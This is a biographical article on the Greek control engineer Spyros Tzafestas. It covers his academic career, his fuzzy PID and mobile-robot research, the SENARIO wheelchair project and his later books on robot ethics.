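# Spyros G. Tzafestas: from control engineering to robot ethics

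## Education, academic posts, editing and honours

Spyros G. Tzafestas (born in Corfu on 3 December 1939) is a Greek control engineer, professor emeritus at the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) and founder of the *Journal of Intelligent and Robotic Systems* (JINT). For nearly four decades he taught and researched how to control industrial processes and robots. He appears in discussions of robot ethics because he later wrote about the moral and social issues these technologies raise, in books including *Roboethics* and *Sociorobot World*.

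Control engineering is the design of devices and programs that measure a system's behaviour and correct it to keep it close to a target. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the measured difference between target and result to decide the next correction. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the boiler on or off. Many classical methods start from equations that describe the system. Intelligent control uses techniques from artificial intelligence, such as fuzzy rules or neural networks, where an exact mathematical model is missing or too complex. A fuzzy rule is an instruction like "if the room is rather cold, heat fairly strongly", with the vague words defined numerically. Roboethics, or robot ethics, is the branch of applied ethics concerned with the design, building and use of robots. Control engineering and roboethics overlap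 because a control engineer chooses a machine's target, and which targets people ought to accept is an ethical question.

Almost every biographical fact about Tzafestas comes from Tzafestas himself or his university. The fullest dated account is his staff biography, *Spyros Tzafestas*, from the National Technical University of Athens. His own pages, hosted by the university, add details about the laboratory, teaching and conferences. A third account accompanies one of his books at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. It must date from between 2006 and 2009, because it describes him as both emeritus and the serving director of an institute he left in 2009. These accounts agree on the outline of his career but differ on several dates.

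### From physics to a chair at Patras

Tzafestas received a B.Sc. in physics from Athens University in 1963 and a postgraduate diploma in communications there in 1964. He then went to Britain, where in 1967 he received an M.Sc. (Eng.) in control from London University and the Diploma of Imperial College (D.I.C.) in electrical engineering. Imperial College was then part of London University. He received a Ph.D. in systems and control from Southampton University in March 1969.

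In the same year he joined Demokritos, the nuclear research centre in Athens, as a research leader for computer control and automation. According to the National Technical University of Athens biography he "returned" there, which suggests an earlier stay before his British degrees, but none of the three accounts describes one. His early publications reflect the centre's nuclear work. dblp's *Spyros G. Tzafestas*, his entry in a computer science bibliography, lists among his first conference papers a 1975 study with N. Chrysochoides on feedback control of nuclear reactors.

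In October 1973, at 33, Tzafestas became professor of control systems in the electrical engineering department of the University of Patras, where he stayed until March 1985. The National Technical University of Athens' *Courses Taught* lists 20 undergraduate and 6 postgraduate courses for the Demokritos and Patras years together, on subjects as varied as electronics, computers, stochastic processes and digital signal processing. He also began to organise international meetings, first in Athens in 1978 and then at Patras in 1979.

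On his pages at the National Technical University of Athens, Tzafestas divides his research into two broad periods, the first of which ends with his time at Patras. In that period he worked mainly on the mathematical control of systems whose state varies across space as well as time.

### The Athens laboratory and ICCS

In 1985 Tzafestas moved to NTUA, where he took a post in control and robotics at the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering. He taught new courses there on robotics, expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), intelligent control and neurofuzzy control, which combines neural networks with fuzzy rules. His postgraduate courses included one on advanced topics of artificial intelligence in robotics. According to Akademibokhandeln, he also held visiting posts at the University of Calabria in 1985 and 1987, at Delft in 1991 and at MIT in 1992.

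Most of the research took place in a laboratory that began in 1985 as the Intelligent Robotics and Control Unit and later became the Intelligent Robotics and Automation Laboratory. According to the National Technical University of Athens' *Current Research*, the laboratory focused on industrial robots, mobile service robots and factory production. The group studied how to control such systems, detect and diagnose their faults, and plan and schedule manufacturing. It also worked on robot vision and took part in national and European projects.

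Students completed 21 doctorates and 130 master's diploma theses there between 1985 and 2010. This averages a little under one doctorate and about five diploma theses a year, a respectable output for a single laboratory. The figures cover the whole laboratory, so they do not show how many theses Tzafestas supervised himself, and they include the four years after his retirement. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Spyros Tzafestas* lists one student, George Moustris, who finished at NTUA in 2010. The two had published together since 2005, so the later doctorates may well include work that started before Tzafestas retired. The project relies on public submissions, and its list is plainly incomplete.

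Tzafestas retired from the chair and the laboratory on 31 August 2006. He directed the Institute of Communication and Computer Systems (ICCS), a research institute attached to NTUA, from 1999 to 2009. As an emeritus, he led a group there on intelligent automation systems, working mainly within national and European projects.

### The journal and the book series

Tzafestas was the founding editor of the Journal of Intelligent & Robotic Systems (JINT), which first appeared in 1988, and he remained its editor-in-chief until 2006. An editor-in-chief decides which submissions go to referees and which are published, so he had some influence over what counted as part of a field that was still young. Robotics journals already existed, but JINT's title combined robots with "intelligent" systems, as his own teaching and research at Athens had come to do.

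He often wrote for the journal himself. Its first issue has a book review by him, and its second has a paper he wrote with George Stavrakakis and Anastasios Zagorianos on adaptive control of robots. "A framework for knowledge-based control", written with Antoni Ligeza, appeared a year later. Of the 108 journal items under his name in dblp, about half appeared in JINT. Roughly twenty of those are editorials, introductions to special issues or book reviews, which leaves a large number of research papers in a journal that he ran for most of the period.

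The stated purpose of the *Journal of Intelligent and Robotic Systems* is to join theory to practice. The robotics trade site AZoRobotics says the journal takes contributions on every stage from the first concept through prototypes to the finished commercial product. The laboratory in Athens, with its industrial projects, worked in much the same way.

Tzafestas (2006) took leave of the editorship in a one-page note, *Staring at the Second Life Period of the Journal*. ("Staring" is presumably a misprint for "Starting".) The title describes the change of editor as the start of a second life for the journal. By 2018 its editor-in-chief was Kimon Valavanis, who had written with Tzafestas in JINT as early as 1990. That February, Valavanis (2018), in *From the Editor-in-Chief*, introduced a new page format and a cover that would carry a picture from a paper in each issue. The thirtieth-anniversary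 issue followed in July. According to dblp's *Journal of Intelligent and Robotic Systems, Volume 91*, it opens with notes from Valavanis, from Tzafestas as founding editor and from Nathalie Jacobs, and includes a 24-page survey of the control and navigation of mobile robots by Tzafestas, who was then 78.

JINT's more recent statement of scope, which the literature aggregator X-MOL reproduces, includes robot ethics. It is unclear when the subject was added or who suggested it.

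Besides editing the journal, Tzafestas ran a Kluwer book series on microprocessor-based and intelligent systems engineering from 1993 to 2006, then became chief editor of a Springer series on intelligent systems, control and automation. According to his National Technical University of Athens biography, he edited 30 research books, 20 volumes of conference proceedings and 26 special issues of journals, and wrote eight books for international publishers and seven in Greek.

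Akademibokhandeln's biography of Tzafestas also lists 60 book chapters, associate editorships at 15 journals and more than 700 journal and conference papers. The paper count is hard to check because the biography is the only source for it. dblp lists 108 journal items and 26 conference papers, but much of the gap must come from its thin coverage of control engineering, especially before the late 1980s.

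### Conferences and the European Control Association

The proceedings came out of a long run of meetings. The National Technical University of Athens' *Conferences* lists 33 that Tzafestas organised, chaired or co-chaired between 1978 and 2007, at least 18 of them in Greece. The most prominent early one was the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, the field's main annual gathering, held in Athens in December 1986. (The IEEE is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body based in the United States.) In June 1991 he brought two meetings to Corfu, including the first European Robotics and Intelligent Systems Conference, and in June 2001 there were three on Santorini within one week. Judging by their titles, a few of the meetings already covered subjects beyond the factory, including a 1993 conference on systems engineering "in the service of human" and a 1997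 symposium on mobile robots in health care.

Tzafestas was general chairman of the European Control Conference on Kos in July 2007, which the European Control Association (EUCA) organised. EUCA's short history traces the association's origin to 1990 and to control researchers from across the European Union. The aim, according to EUCA's *European Control Conference 2007* (2007), is "stimulating contacts among academic and industrial professionals", along with scientific exchange within and beyond Europe.

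Tzafestas was also the association's president. The abstract of an April 2008 magazine interview, *People in Control [interviews with Spyros G. Tzafestas and May-Win Thein]* (2008), introduces him as the "current president". The dates of his term are less certain, but it had ended by 2010, since László Keviczky, general chair of the 2009 conference, was president from 2010 to 2012, according to Akademibokhandeln's biography of Keviczky.

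### Honours

Tzafestas is a Life Fellow of the IEEE and a Fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the British body that was the Institution of Electrical Engineers until 2006. Fellow is the highest grade of membership in both. The IEEE elects Fellows from nominees who have made outstanding contributions to the profession, and each year it may elect no more than one in a thousand of its voting members. "Life" refers to age and length of membership and is not a further distinction.

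Southampton awarded Tzafestas a D.Sc. in 1978. In Britain this is a higher doctorate, a degree above the Ph.D. that a university gives after examining a substantial body of published research. He also has two honorary doctorates in engineering, from the Technical University of Munich (1997) and the École Centrale de Lille (2003). Honorary doctorates involve no such examination. The Technical University of Crete's *Doctor Honoris Causa Award Ceremony* calls them "the highest academic honour" and says they go to people with significant scientific work or valuable services to society, a very broad criterion.

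He also received the Ktesibios Award of the Mediterranean Control Association in 2001. Ktesibios was an engineer in ancient Alexandria whose water clock is often cited as the first feedback device. Akademibokhandeln also lists an award from the Greek Society of Writers. The university's biography mentions entries in more than 20 international biographical volumes, but these are weak evidence of standing because many such volumes rely on information supplied by their subjects.

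Tzafestas had received his academic degrees and the Ktesibios Award by 2003, before his books on ethics. They are good evidence of his reputation as an engineer, but no evidence of the quality of his later moral arguments.

### Where the biographies disagree

None of the disagreements changes the shape of the career, but anyone who cites a date should know about them.

| Point | University biography | Other version |
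|---|---|---|
| Athens diploma | Communications, 1964 | Electronics, 1965 (Akademibokhandeln) |
| Years at Demokritos | From 1969; Patras begins in October 1973 | 1969–72 (his own research page) |
| Departure from Patras | March 1985 | 1984 (Akademibokhandeln and his own pages) |
| Head of the laboratory | Until August 2006, no starting year | 1996 to 2006 (his own page) |
| Full name of ICCS | Institute of Communication and Computer Systems | Institute of Communication and Control Systems (Akademibokhandeln) |

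The National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) biography is the better source in most of these cases. It often gives months where the others give only years, and for posts and institutes at the university, it comes from his employer. The two dates for leaving Patras seem to differ only by rounding. There is less reason to prefer the biography for the Athens diploma, because NTUA did not award the diploma and presumably took the details from Tzafestas.

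The two versions of when he became head of the laboratory can both be true. The university's wording could be read to mean that he was director from his arrival in 1985, but it does not say so. His personal page at the National Technical University of Athens lists him as head only from 1996, which is the only starting year on record. The unit may have taken its later name that year, and he may have become head under that name, but this is a guess.

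Academic Influence's *Spyros G. Tzafestas*, an automatically compiled profile, is unreliable. It lists all three of his degrees as electrical engineering degrees from NTUA, which contradicts every other account. It also lists a journal, "User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction", as the first of his works.

The university's undated page describes Tzafestas as an emeritus who continues his scientific work at NTUA. The newest publications under his name in dblp are from 2018.

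## Research and textbooks in control and robotics

Tzafestas first worked on systems that engineers could describe in exact equations. From the late 1980s, he moved towards fuzzy rules, neural networks and robots. The 1975 paper on nuclear reactors belongs to the earlier work. A reactor is a multivariable system, in which several inputs affect several outputs, so correcting one quantity can upset another. The paper's title refers to state feedback, in which the controller calculates the system's inputs from its full internal state.

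Tzafestas's main subject at Patras was systems that vary over space as well as time, which pose a further difficulty. A thermostat controls one temperature, but the temperature of a steel bar in a furnace varies from point to point, and heat flows between the points. Engineers describe the bar with a partial differential equation, which links the change over time at each point to the differences along the bar. They have to control all those temperatures with a handful of sensors and heaters. Tzafestas kept up this interest for a long time, and dblp lists two encyclopaedia entries by him on such equations from 1992.

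By then most of his new papers were on other subjects. In 1990 he and Keigo Watanabe published learning algorithms for neural networks, and over the next decade he wrote on fuzzy and neural control of robot arms, welding and mobile robots. He also continued to use the older mathematics. In a 1996 paper, he, Costas Tzafestas and Mark Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, applied sliding-mode control, a conventional technique for systems with uncertain parameters, to a two-legged robot.

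The turn to fuzzy rules came about because experienced human operators often ran complex plants better than classical automatic controllers did, as Tzafestas (1994) explained in *Fuzzy systems and fuzzy expert control*. His main example is the cement kiln, a rotating steel tube about 130 metres long. The process inside is too complex to model accurately, but operators have rules of thumb about the load on the motor and the lime left in the product. One fuzzy controller for kilns had 75 such rules, and a simpler version had 13.

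### PID control and fuzzy logic

The best-known of Tzafestas's fuzzy methods improves an older device, the PID controller. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of its formula:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, the target minus the measured value, and u is the command to the machine, such as how far to open a valve. The proportional term scales with the present error. A larger Kp gives a faster response but also more oscillation. The integral term adds up past errors, so even a small error that persists will in time produce a correction strong enough to remove it. This term also tends to carry the output past the target, which engineers call overshoot. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and slows the output when it approaches the target quickly.

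The Ziegler–Nichols method is a standard way to choose the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. The engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises Kp until the output oscillates steadily. The engineer then sets Kp to 0.6 of that critical value and derives the other two gains from the period of the oscillation. The resulting controller usually responds quickly but overshoots. Any fixed setting is a compromise, because strong gains help when the output is far from its target but make control worse when it is close.

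Fuzzy logic, which underlies fuzzy rules, works with sets that have no sharp boundary. If "about 15°C" were an ordinary set running from 13.5 to 16.5°C, then 13.4°C would be outside it. In a fuzzy set, each temperature belongs to "about 15°C" to a degree between 0 and 1. If the degree is 1 at 15°C and falls in a straight line to 0 at 12.5 and 17.5°C, then 14°C belongs to degree 0.6. The temperature is known exactly and only the word "about" is vague, so this degree is not a probability. In the simplest version, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1.

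Several rules can apply at once, each to some degree. In one of Tzafestas's examples, three rules give outputs of 17, 24 and 15, and their conditions hold to degrees 0.25, 0.2 and 0.375. The controller averages the outputs, weighted by those degrees, to get 17.8. As conditions change, the output therefore moves gradually from one rule's value towards another's.

### The incremental fuzzy PID controller

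In *Incremental fuzzy expert PID control* (1990), Tzafestas and Papanikolopoulos kept the PID formula and used a fuzzy table to make small changes to its gains while the system was running. The Dutch-based researchers van Nauta Lemke and De-zhao had already put a fuzzy supervisor over a PID controller in 1985. The new method replaced the supervisor's rules with an enlarged version of a table that MacVicar-Whelan had published in 1976. That table follows the habits of human operators, who make no change when the output is steady and on target, do little when an error is already correcting itself, and otherwise act according to the size and direction of the error.

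The 1994 overview sets out the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Choose starting gains by a conventional method such as Ziegler–Nichols.
2. At short, regular intervals, measure the error and its change since the last reading.
3. Convert each of the two numbers to one of 14 levels, from −6 (extra large and negative) to +6 (extra large and positive), with separate levels for just below and just above zero.
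4. Find the entry for that pair of levels in a 14-by-14 table. Entries also run from −6 to +6.
5. Multiply the entry by three small constants, k1, k2 and k3, and add the results to Kp, Ki and Kd.
6. Calculate the command u with the new gains, then return to step 2.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the table entry. Suppose the target has just risen from 0 to 1, and the error has fallen from 0.43 to 0.40 in a tenth of a second. Suppose also that level 1 starts at 0.01 and each level covers twice the range of the one before. The error is then at level +6 and its change, −0.03, is at level −2, for which the table entry is +2. If the gains are Kp = 2.0, Ki = 1.0 and Kd = 0.5, and the constants are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the new gains are 2.10, 1.04 and 0.52. With an accumulated error of 0.20, the old gains would give a command of 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.85, and the new gains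 give 0.84 + 0.208 − 0.156 = 0.892, about 5 per cent more.

If the output later passes the target by 0.05 and is still climbing at the same rate, the levels are −3 and −2 and the entry is −3. All three gains fall, which weakens the integral term when it would otherwise prolong the overshoot.

For the tests, Tzafestas used a second table, which replaced each entry in the first with the natural logarithm of its magnitude and kept its sign. An entry of 6 becomes 1.79 and an entry of 1 becomes 0, so the gains do not change over a wider region around the target. The controlled system was a mathematical model with three stages, each with a time constant that describes how slowly it responds. The results table compares ordinary Ziegler–Nichols gains with the fuzzy adjustment.

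| Time constants (seconds) | Overshoot, fixed gains | Overshoot, fuzzy | Rise time, fixed gains | Rise time, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 15% | 1% | 0.175 s | 0.1 s |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 14% | 2% | 0.6 s | 0.55 s |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 17% | Nearly 0% | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

Overshoot almost disappears in all three cases, and the response is no slower. One round of adjustment took just under a millisecond on a Z-80, an 8-bit processor of the 1970s, so the method was practical for factory equipment of the time.

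The rise times seem less reliable than the overshoots. The controller read the table every 0.08 seconds, so in the first test it could adjust only once or twice during the rise. The third system also rises more slowly than the first, which is odd because none of its stages is slower. Ziegler–Nichols gains are easy to beat on overshoot, which a careful engineer could have reduced by hand.

Another limit is that the formulas suit a rising target. When the target drops, the error is negative and the same table lowers the gains during the approach, so the engineer would have to reverse the signs. Tzafestas checked stability with Routh's table, a calculation that shows whether a system's oscillations will die out. This works for fixed gains, but a system whose gains keep changing can in principle become unstable even if every individual setting passes. Keeping the adjustments small reduces that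 risk but doesn't remove it.

The term "fuzzy" is also somewhat loose, because the running controller looks up whole-number levels in a fixed table and never calculates a degree of membership. The main idea it takes from fuzzy control is writing down an operator's habits. Tzafestas continued in this direction and in 2001 published an incremental fuzzy supervisor for injection moulding with G. A. Vagelatos and Gerasimos Rigatos.

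### SENARIO, a navigation system for wheelchairs

SENARIO was a European project of the 1990s that applied robot navigation to powered wheelchairs. *Smart wheelchairs* (Simpson, 2005) cites a survey that shows the need for such work. Clinicians said that 9 to 10 per cent of patients trained on a powered wheelchair found it extremely difficult or impossible to use in daily life. For steering and manoeuvring alone, the figure was 40 per cent.

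CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, has the original plan. Ultrasonic sensors would detect obstacles by their echoes, an odometer would measure the distance travelled and an inclinometer would measure the chair's tilt. An odometer can track movement only from a known starting point, so a laser range finder or a set of beacons would establish where the chair was. This information would go to a central "risk avoidance" subsystem. The other four subsystems would handle sensing, positioning, the user's control panel and power to the motors.

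The plan had a teach mode, for storing routes around a home or another familiar place, and a run mode with two levels of autonomy. In semi-autonomous driving, the user steers while the system monitors the surroundings and, depending on the level of risk, warns the user, intervenes or does both. In autonomous driving, the user picks a stored route and the chair follows it, dealing with possible collisions on the way. The user chooses the destination in both cases, and this division of control between user and chair also bears on the ethics of assistive robots.

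*The autonomous mobile robot SENARIO* (Katevas, Sgours and colleagues, 1997), which Tzafestas wrote with seven others, reported the project's progress. Users could give ordinary motion commands by joystick or voice, and semi-autonomous driving with obstacle avoidance was fully working. In autonomous driving, the user now named a goal and the chair travelled to it. This was still experimental, and the abstract calls the results "very encouraging" but gives no figures.

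A self-driving wheelchair has to work out its position, even in a busy building where people block its sensors. In *Self localisation in the SENARIO autonomous wheelchair*, Beattie and Bishop (1998) used many simple search processes to explore possible positions in parallel. The processes competed and cooperated until they converged on the most likely position. Trials with the wheelchair indicated that the technique was practical and robust.

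These are the developers' own verdicts on a prototype, and they say little about how disabled people would have fared with it every day. SENARIO was also one of many such projects. Simpson lists more than forty smart wheelchairs, and several others combined obstacle avoidance with autonomous travel, including Orpheus, from Tzafestas's own university. (Simpson places SENARIO in Finland, but CORDIS gives its coordinator's address as Athens.)

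### Engineering after retirement

In retirement, according to his page at the National Technical University of Athens, Tzafestas concentrated on computational intelligence, a collective name for fuzzy, neural and evolutionary methods. One project put a fuzzy controller on a chip so that a mobile robot could follow a path. The main account is Tzafestas, Moustris and Deliparaschos (2010), *Fuzzy logic path tracking control for autonomous non-holonomic mobile robots*.

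*Design Paradigms of Intelligent Control Systems on a Chip* (Deliparaschos and Tzafestas, 2018) describes the same system. Although posted in 2018, the paper cites nothing after 2008, so it is evidence of work from about that time. They built the controller on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It had two inputs with nine fuzzy sets each, which makes 81 possible rules. Because no more than two neighbouring sets overlap, at most four rules apply at any moment, and the chip calculated only those. It could accept new data every four clock cycles, or about every 56 billionths of a second.

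The team mounted the chip on a Pioneer robot and tested it on the university campus, on a 25-metre straight path and an S-shaped path of about the same length. The robot steered by odometry, while a separate satellite receiver, accurate to about a centimetre, recorded its actual position. According to its odometry, the robot stayed very close to the path. But small odometry errors add up, and Deliparaschos and Tzafestas found that they severely degraded the actual performance. The weak point was therefore the robot's estimate of its position, which a faster chip could not improve. As a next step, they proposed feeding live satellite positions to the controller.

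The paper also reports a chip that ran a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by selection and random variation. The chip solved a route-planning puzzle about 11,000 times faster than a MATLAB version on an ordinary computer. But the puzzle had only eight cities, which allow 2,520 different round trips, few enough to check one by one.

Tzafestas's last engineering papers to present new methods concern fault detection. A feedback controller acts on its sensor readings, so a faulty sensor can make it correct an error that does not exist. A common remedy is to compare each measurement with the prediction of a model of the machine and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. Tzafestas had worked on this before he retired, including in a 2004 paper with Elias Skoundrianos on faults in the wheels of a mobile robot. In 2013 he, Konstantinos Michail, Kyriakos Deliparaschos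 and Argyrios Zolotas applied AI-based detection of sensor and actuator faults to a magnetic levitation suspension, and in 2016 they published a journal paper on industrial applications. Both titles emphasize the need for little computation, which was also an advantage claimed for the fuzzy PID controller in 1990.

### *Introduction to Mobile Robot Control*

The textbook *Introduction to Mobile Robot Control* (2013) brings together much of this field. Tzafestas (2018) followed its structure in *Mobile Robot Control and Navigation*, the survey for JINT's thirtieth anniversary. Both deal mainly with wheeled robots. They start with equations of motion and go on to conventional, adaptive, fuzzy, neural and camera-based control. They then cover path planning, localisation and mapping, and the software that integrates a robot's functions.

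In the simplest model in the survey, a robot at position (x, y), facing in direction φ and moving forward at speed v, obeys dx/dt = v·cos φ and dy/dt = v·sin φ. Eliminating v gives −(dx/dt)·sin φ + (dy/dt)·cos φ = 0, which means that the robot cannot slide sideways. Engineers call this a nonholonomic constraint, and it is why a driver has to manoeuvre to reach a parking space that is only a metre to the side. A typical controller first calculates the forward and turning speeds that will bring the robot back to its path, then the motor forces that will produce those speeds.

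Although it is called an introduction, the book suits advanced engineering students, as well as researchers who want many methods in one place. It requires calculus, linear algebra and some control theory, and the more advanced parts use differential geometry.

These methods now belong largely to the history of robotics. The 2018 survey describes mobile robots as machines that "generally think by themselves", which overstates the autonomy of the robots it covers, and it mentions deep learning only briefly, as a possible future solution. Since then, much research has turned to large neural networks that learn from recorded movements and convert camera images and spoken or written instructions into actions. Conventional feedback controllers often still run the motors in these systems.

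## How Tzafestas came to write on ethics

Tzafestas was 75 and had been an engineer for more than 45 years when his first book devoted to robot ethics came out in the summer of 2015. No first-person account of why he took up the subject is readily available. The most likely place for one is his April 2008 interview in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, part of a six-page *People in Control* feature that he shared with May-Win Thein. The feature's catalogue entry lists keywords such as mobile robots, navigation and service robots, but none on ethics, though the interview may still have covered it.

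On his page at the National Technical University of Athens, Tzafestas puts control and robotics first, then says he also writes and edits on the "humanistic, societal, moral/ethical, and philosophical issues" of information technology, automation and robots. He gives no reasons there for taking up these issues, so any account of his motives is inference from what he published and when.

### Early work on robots as helpers

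Tzafestas had two pieces in the March 2001 issue of *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. One was a guest editorial, *Research on autonomous robotic wheelchairs in Europe* (2001), on a subject he knew from SENARIO. dblp lists articles in that issue on a wheelchair for crowded public places and on "a versatile and safe mobility assistant".

The second piece, *How far away is "artificial man"* (Fukuda, Michelini and colleagues, 2001), had six authors, including Kimon Valavanis, who later edited JINT. They argued that the progress of robotics since the 1950s, though useful and profitable, had been a side activity, and that the lasting aim was to build a humanoid robot that could take over skilled jobs. They proposed thinking of this robot as a personal helper in the home, which would need human-like motion, intelligence and communication.

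In the article's closing sentence, the authors imagined that biologists might one day produce a "perfect personal robot", a cloned and genetically engineered human, "despite all the ethical, moral, and sociological problems that may exist". They did not discuss those problems there. One of the six authors, Veljko Potkonjak, later returned to the question in *Is Artificial Man Still Far Away*, which has a separate section on ethical and legal issues.

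In March 2003, Bourbakis and Tzafestas (2003) introduced another issue of the magazine with a one-page editorial, *Bioengineering for people with disabilities*. According to dblp, the issue had articles on navigation aids for blind people, hearing prostheses and a robotic wheelchair. Tzafestas also contributed to a paper on how robots could imitate human handwriting.

These pieces show a steady interest in what robots could do for disabled people, but they are weak evidence that Tzafestas was interested in ethics as a subject. An engineer can build a safer wheelchair without asking who may see the data it collects or when it should override its user's commands.

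### *Human and Nature Minding Automation*

Tzafestas's first book on the human side of technology was *Human and Nature Minding Automation* (2010). A bookseller dates the hardback to 18 December 2009, so he must have written it within about three years of retiring from his chair. "Minding" here means "taking care of". He argues that automation should exist in "symbiosis" with people and nature, and that this would make technology, the environment and the economy sustainable.

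The thesis has two parts. Human-minding automation takes account of job satisfaction, human values and ease of use. Nature-minding industry chooses the production methods that do least harm to the environment, and considers human, economic, natural and cultural resources together, over the short and long term. A factory's controller might keep output and quality close to a set level, and Tzafestas wanted designers to consider the worker and the surroundings as well.

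The goal is too broad to settle what to do when its parts conflict, as when a cleaner process needs fewer workers. The book is still largely about engineering. In the chapter list, Tzafestas groups human values with psychology, physical strength and human error, as factors a designer must allow for. Other chapters cover supervisory control, modelling and simulation. He used the word "symbiosis" again in later work, applying it to humans and robots.

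### Two books in the summer of 2015

Roboethics was already a decade old when Tzafestas published on it. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio had coined the word. In a later review article, *Roboethics: Fundamental Concepts and Future Prospects* (2018), Tzafestas named three influential early meetings: a symposium in Sanremo in 2004, a workshop in Barcelona in 2005 and a smaller symposium in Pisa in 2006. Several books had followed, among them *Moral Machines* (2009) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, and *Robot Ethics* (2011), edited by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey.

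In the preface to *Roboethics: A Navigating Overview* (2016), dated February 2015, Tzafestas acknowledged that the subject already had a "rich literature" and presented the book as a tutorial introduction for newcomers. He expected teachers to use it alongside robotics courses.

The preface is also where Tzafestas comes closest to giving a motive. He wrote that the Greek philosophers had put the human being at the centre of their models of life, and that robotics had developed along the same lines, "in the service of mankind". He added that medical, assistive, social and military robots pose major ethical problems because they strongly affect people's lives. This is a good reason for the field to exist, but it does not explain why he in particular joined it. His inclusion of military robots is also hard to reconcile with his claim that robotics developed to serve mankind.

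Tzafestas thanked ICCS, the institute he had directed until 2009, for supporting the project, but did not say what the support was. Springer released the e-book on 27 July 2015 and the hardcover on 7 August, with 2016 as the copyright year. Both years appear in citations, and he used 2015.

The book has 204 pages and twelve chapters. After an introduction, Tzafestas covers ethical theory, artificial intelligence, the types of robot and the general approaches to roboethics. Separate chapters deal with medical, assistive, social and military robots. The tenth chapter is about Japanese ethics, cultural differences and legislation, and the eleventh covers self-driving cars, privacy and cyborgs, which are living beings with mechanical or electronic parts. The last chapter is about "mental robots", by which he means robots with consciousness and a conscience as well as intelligence and autonomy.

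The book's proportions suggest an engineer writing for engineers. It covers seven ethical theories in fewer than five pages and gives almost as much room to four professional codes of conduct. The chapter on robots and their uses is about thirty pages long, as is the chapter on social robots. Nearly half of the social robots chapter is case studies, including children playing with Sony's robot dog AIBO and older people with the robot seal Paro.

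The e-book of *Sociorobot World* came out in 2015, twelve days before that of *Roboethics*, and it also carries a 2016 imprint. "Sociorobot" is Tzafestas's word for a social robot, one that interacts with people as a companion, helper or entertainer. The book divides these robots by build into animal-like ones and walking, wheeled or stationary human-like ones, and explains how they work and learn. Judging by the publisher's description, it is mainly a non-technical guide to the robots and only secondarily about ethics. Ramon Gonzalez Sanchez, who reviewed it for *Computing Reviews* in September 2015, thought robotics had lacked such a general source on social robots.

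### From robots to information technology

After *Roboethics*, Tzafestas wrote on wider subjects. The 344-page *An Introduction to Robophilosophy* (2016, reissued in paperback in June 2023) takes up the theme of the last chapter of *Roboethics*, robots with consciousness and a conscience. In *Systems, Cybernetics, Control, and Automation* (2017), he turned to the philosophical, social and ethical issues of his own discipline.

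In 2018 Tzafestas published four more works besides an editorial: the review article on roboethics, the general paper *Ethics in robotics and automation*, the book *Information, Communication, and Automation Ethics in the Knowledge Society Age*, and the paper *Ethics and Law in the Internet of Things World*. The internet of things is the network of everyday objects, such as meters and household appliances, that exchange data without a person operating them.

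| Date of release | Work | Form and publisher or journal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 (imprint 2010) | *Human and Nature Minding Automation* | Book, Springer |
| 15 July 2015 (imprint 2016) | *Sociorobot World* | Book, Springer |
| 27 July 2015 (imprint 2016) | *Roboethics: A Navigating Overview* | Book, Springer |
| 15 August 2016 | *An Introduction to Robophilosophy* | Book, River Publishers |
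| 2017 | *Systems, Cybernetics, Control, and Automation* | Book, River Publishers |
| 2018 | *Ethics in robotics and automation* | Paper, *International Robotics & Automation Journal* |
| 20 June 2018 | *Roboethics: Fundamental Concepts and Future Prospects* | Review article, *Information* |
| 5 October 2018 | *Information, Communication, and Automation Ethics in the Knowledge Society Age* | Book, Nova Science |
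| October 2018 | *Ethics and Law in the Internet of Things World* | Review article, *Smart Cities* |

### The 2018 special issue and outside scrutiny

The review article on roboethics opened *ROBOETHICS*, a special issue of the journal *Information* that Tzafestas guest-edited. The issue's six research papers, all by other people, ranged well beyond engineering. Ugo Pagallo argued that lawmakers should rule out full legal personhood for robots in the foreseeable future but consider new forms of accountability for what robots do. Herman Tavani argued that some social robots deserve moral consideration. João Silva Sequeira suggested that the limitations of social robots could lead people to reflect on what being social means, and so make societies more human.

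Sara Lumbreras drew on marketing ethics to ask how robots might manipulate customers whose profiles they hold. Jeff Buechner raised two philosophical problems about modelling human moral reasoning in robots, and Raya Jones asked whose vision of a good society guides the design of sociable machines. Tzafestas summarised all six papers in the *Editorial for the Special Issue on "ROBOETHICS"* (2018) without disagreeing with any of them.

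The journal received his own article on 31 May 2018 and accepted it less than two weeks later, on 13 June, the same day it received a revised version. The revision suggests that somebody asked for changes. The journal's policy is single-blind review, in which referees know who the author is, so they could have known that they were assessing the guest editor. It is unclear who made the final decision. The speed is less surprising than it would be for new research, because the article is an introduction and its core, as Tzafestas states in the conclusion, follows the structure of the 2016 book.

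Still, the checking was not very thorough. The published text misspells Veruggio's name where it credits him with the word "roboethics", and it dates the Geneva Convention on civilians to 1944 instead of 1949.

The books raise a similar question, because Tzafestas edited the Springer series in which *Human and Nature Minding Automation*, *Sociorobot World* and *Roboethics* appeared. The twelve-member advisory board listed in *Roboethics* includes Tzafestas, along with Fukuda and Valavanis, his co-authors from 2001. Springer may still have sent the manuscripts to independent readers, but a place in the series is not independent evidence of a book's quality. Reviews and later use by other people are better evidence.

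### Reception

George Bekey, a roboticist and an editor of the 2011 collection *Robot Ethics*, reviewed *Roboethics* for *Computing Reviews* in November 2015. He found the book "remarkably complete and concise" and good enough to serve as the textbook for a course on robot ethics, though "with additional references". That caveat fits a book that introduces many positions briefly. Bekey was well qualified to judge the book, but his praise concerns its coverage and comes from an extract that the publisher chose.

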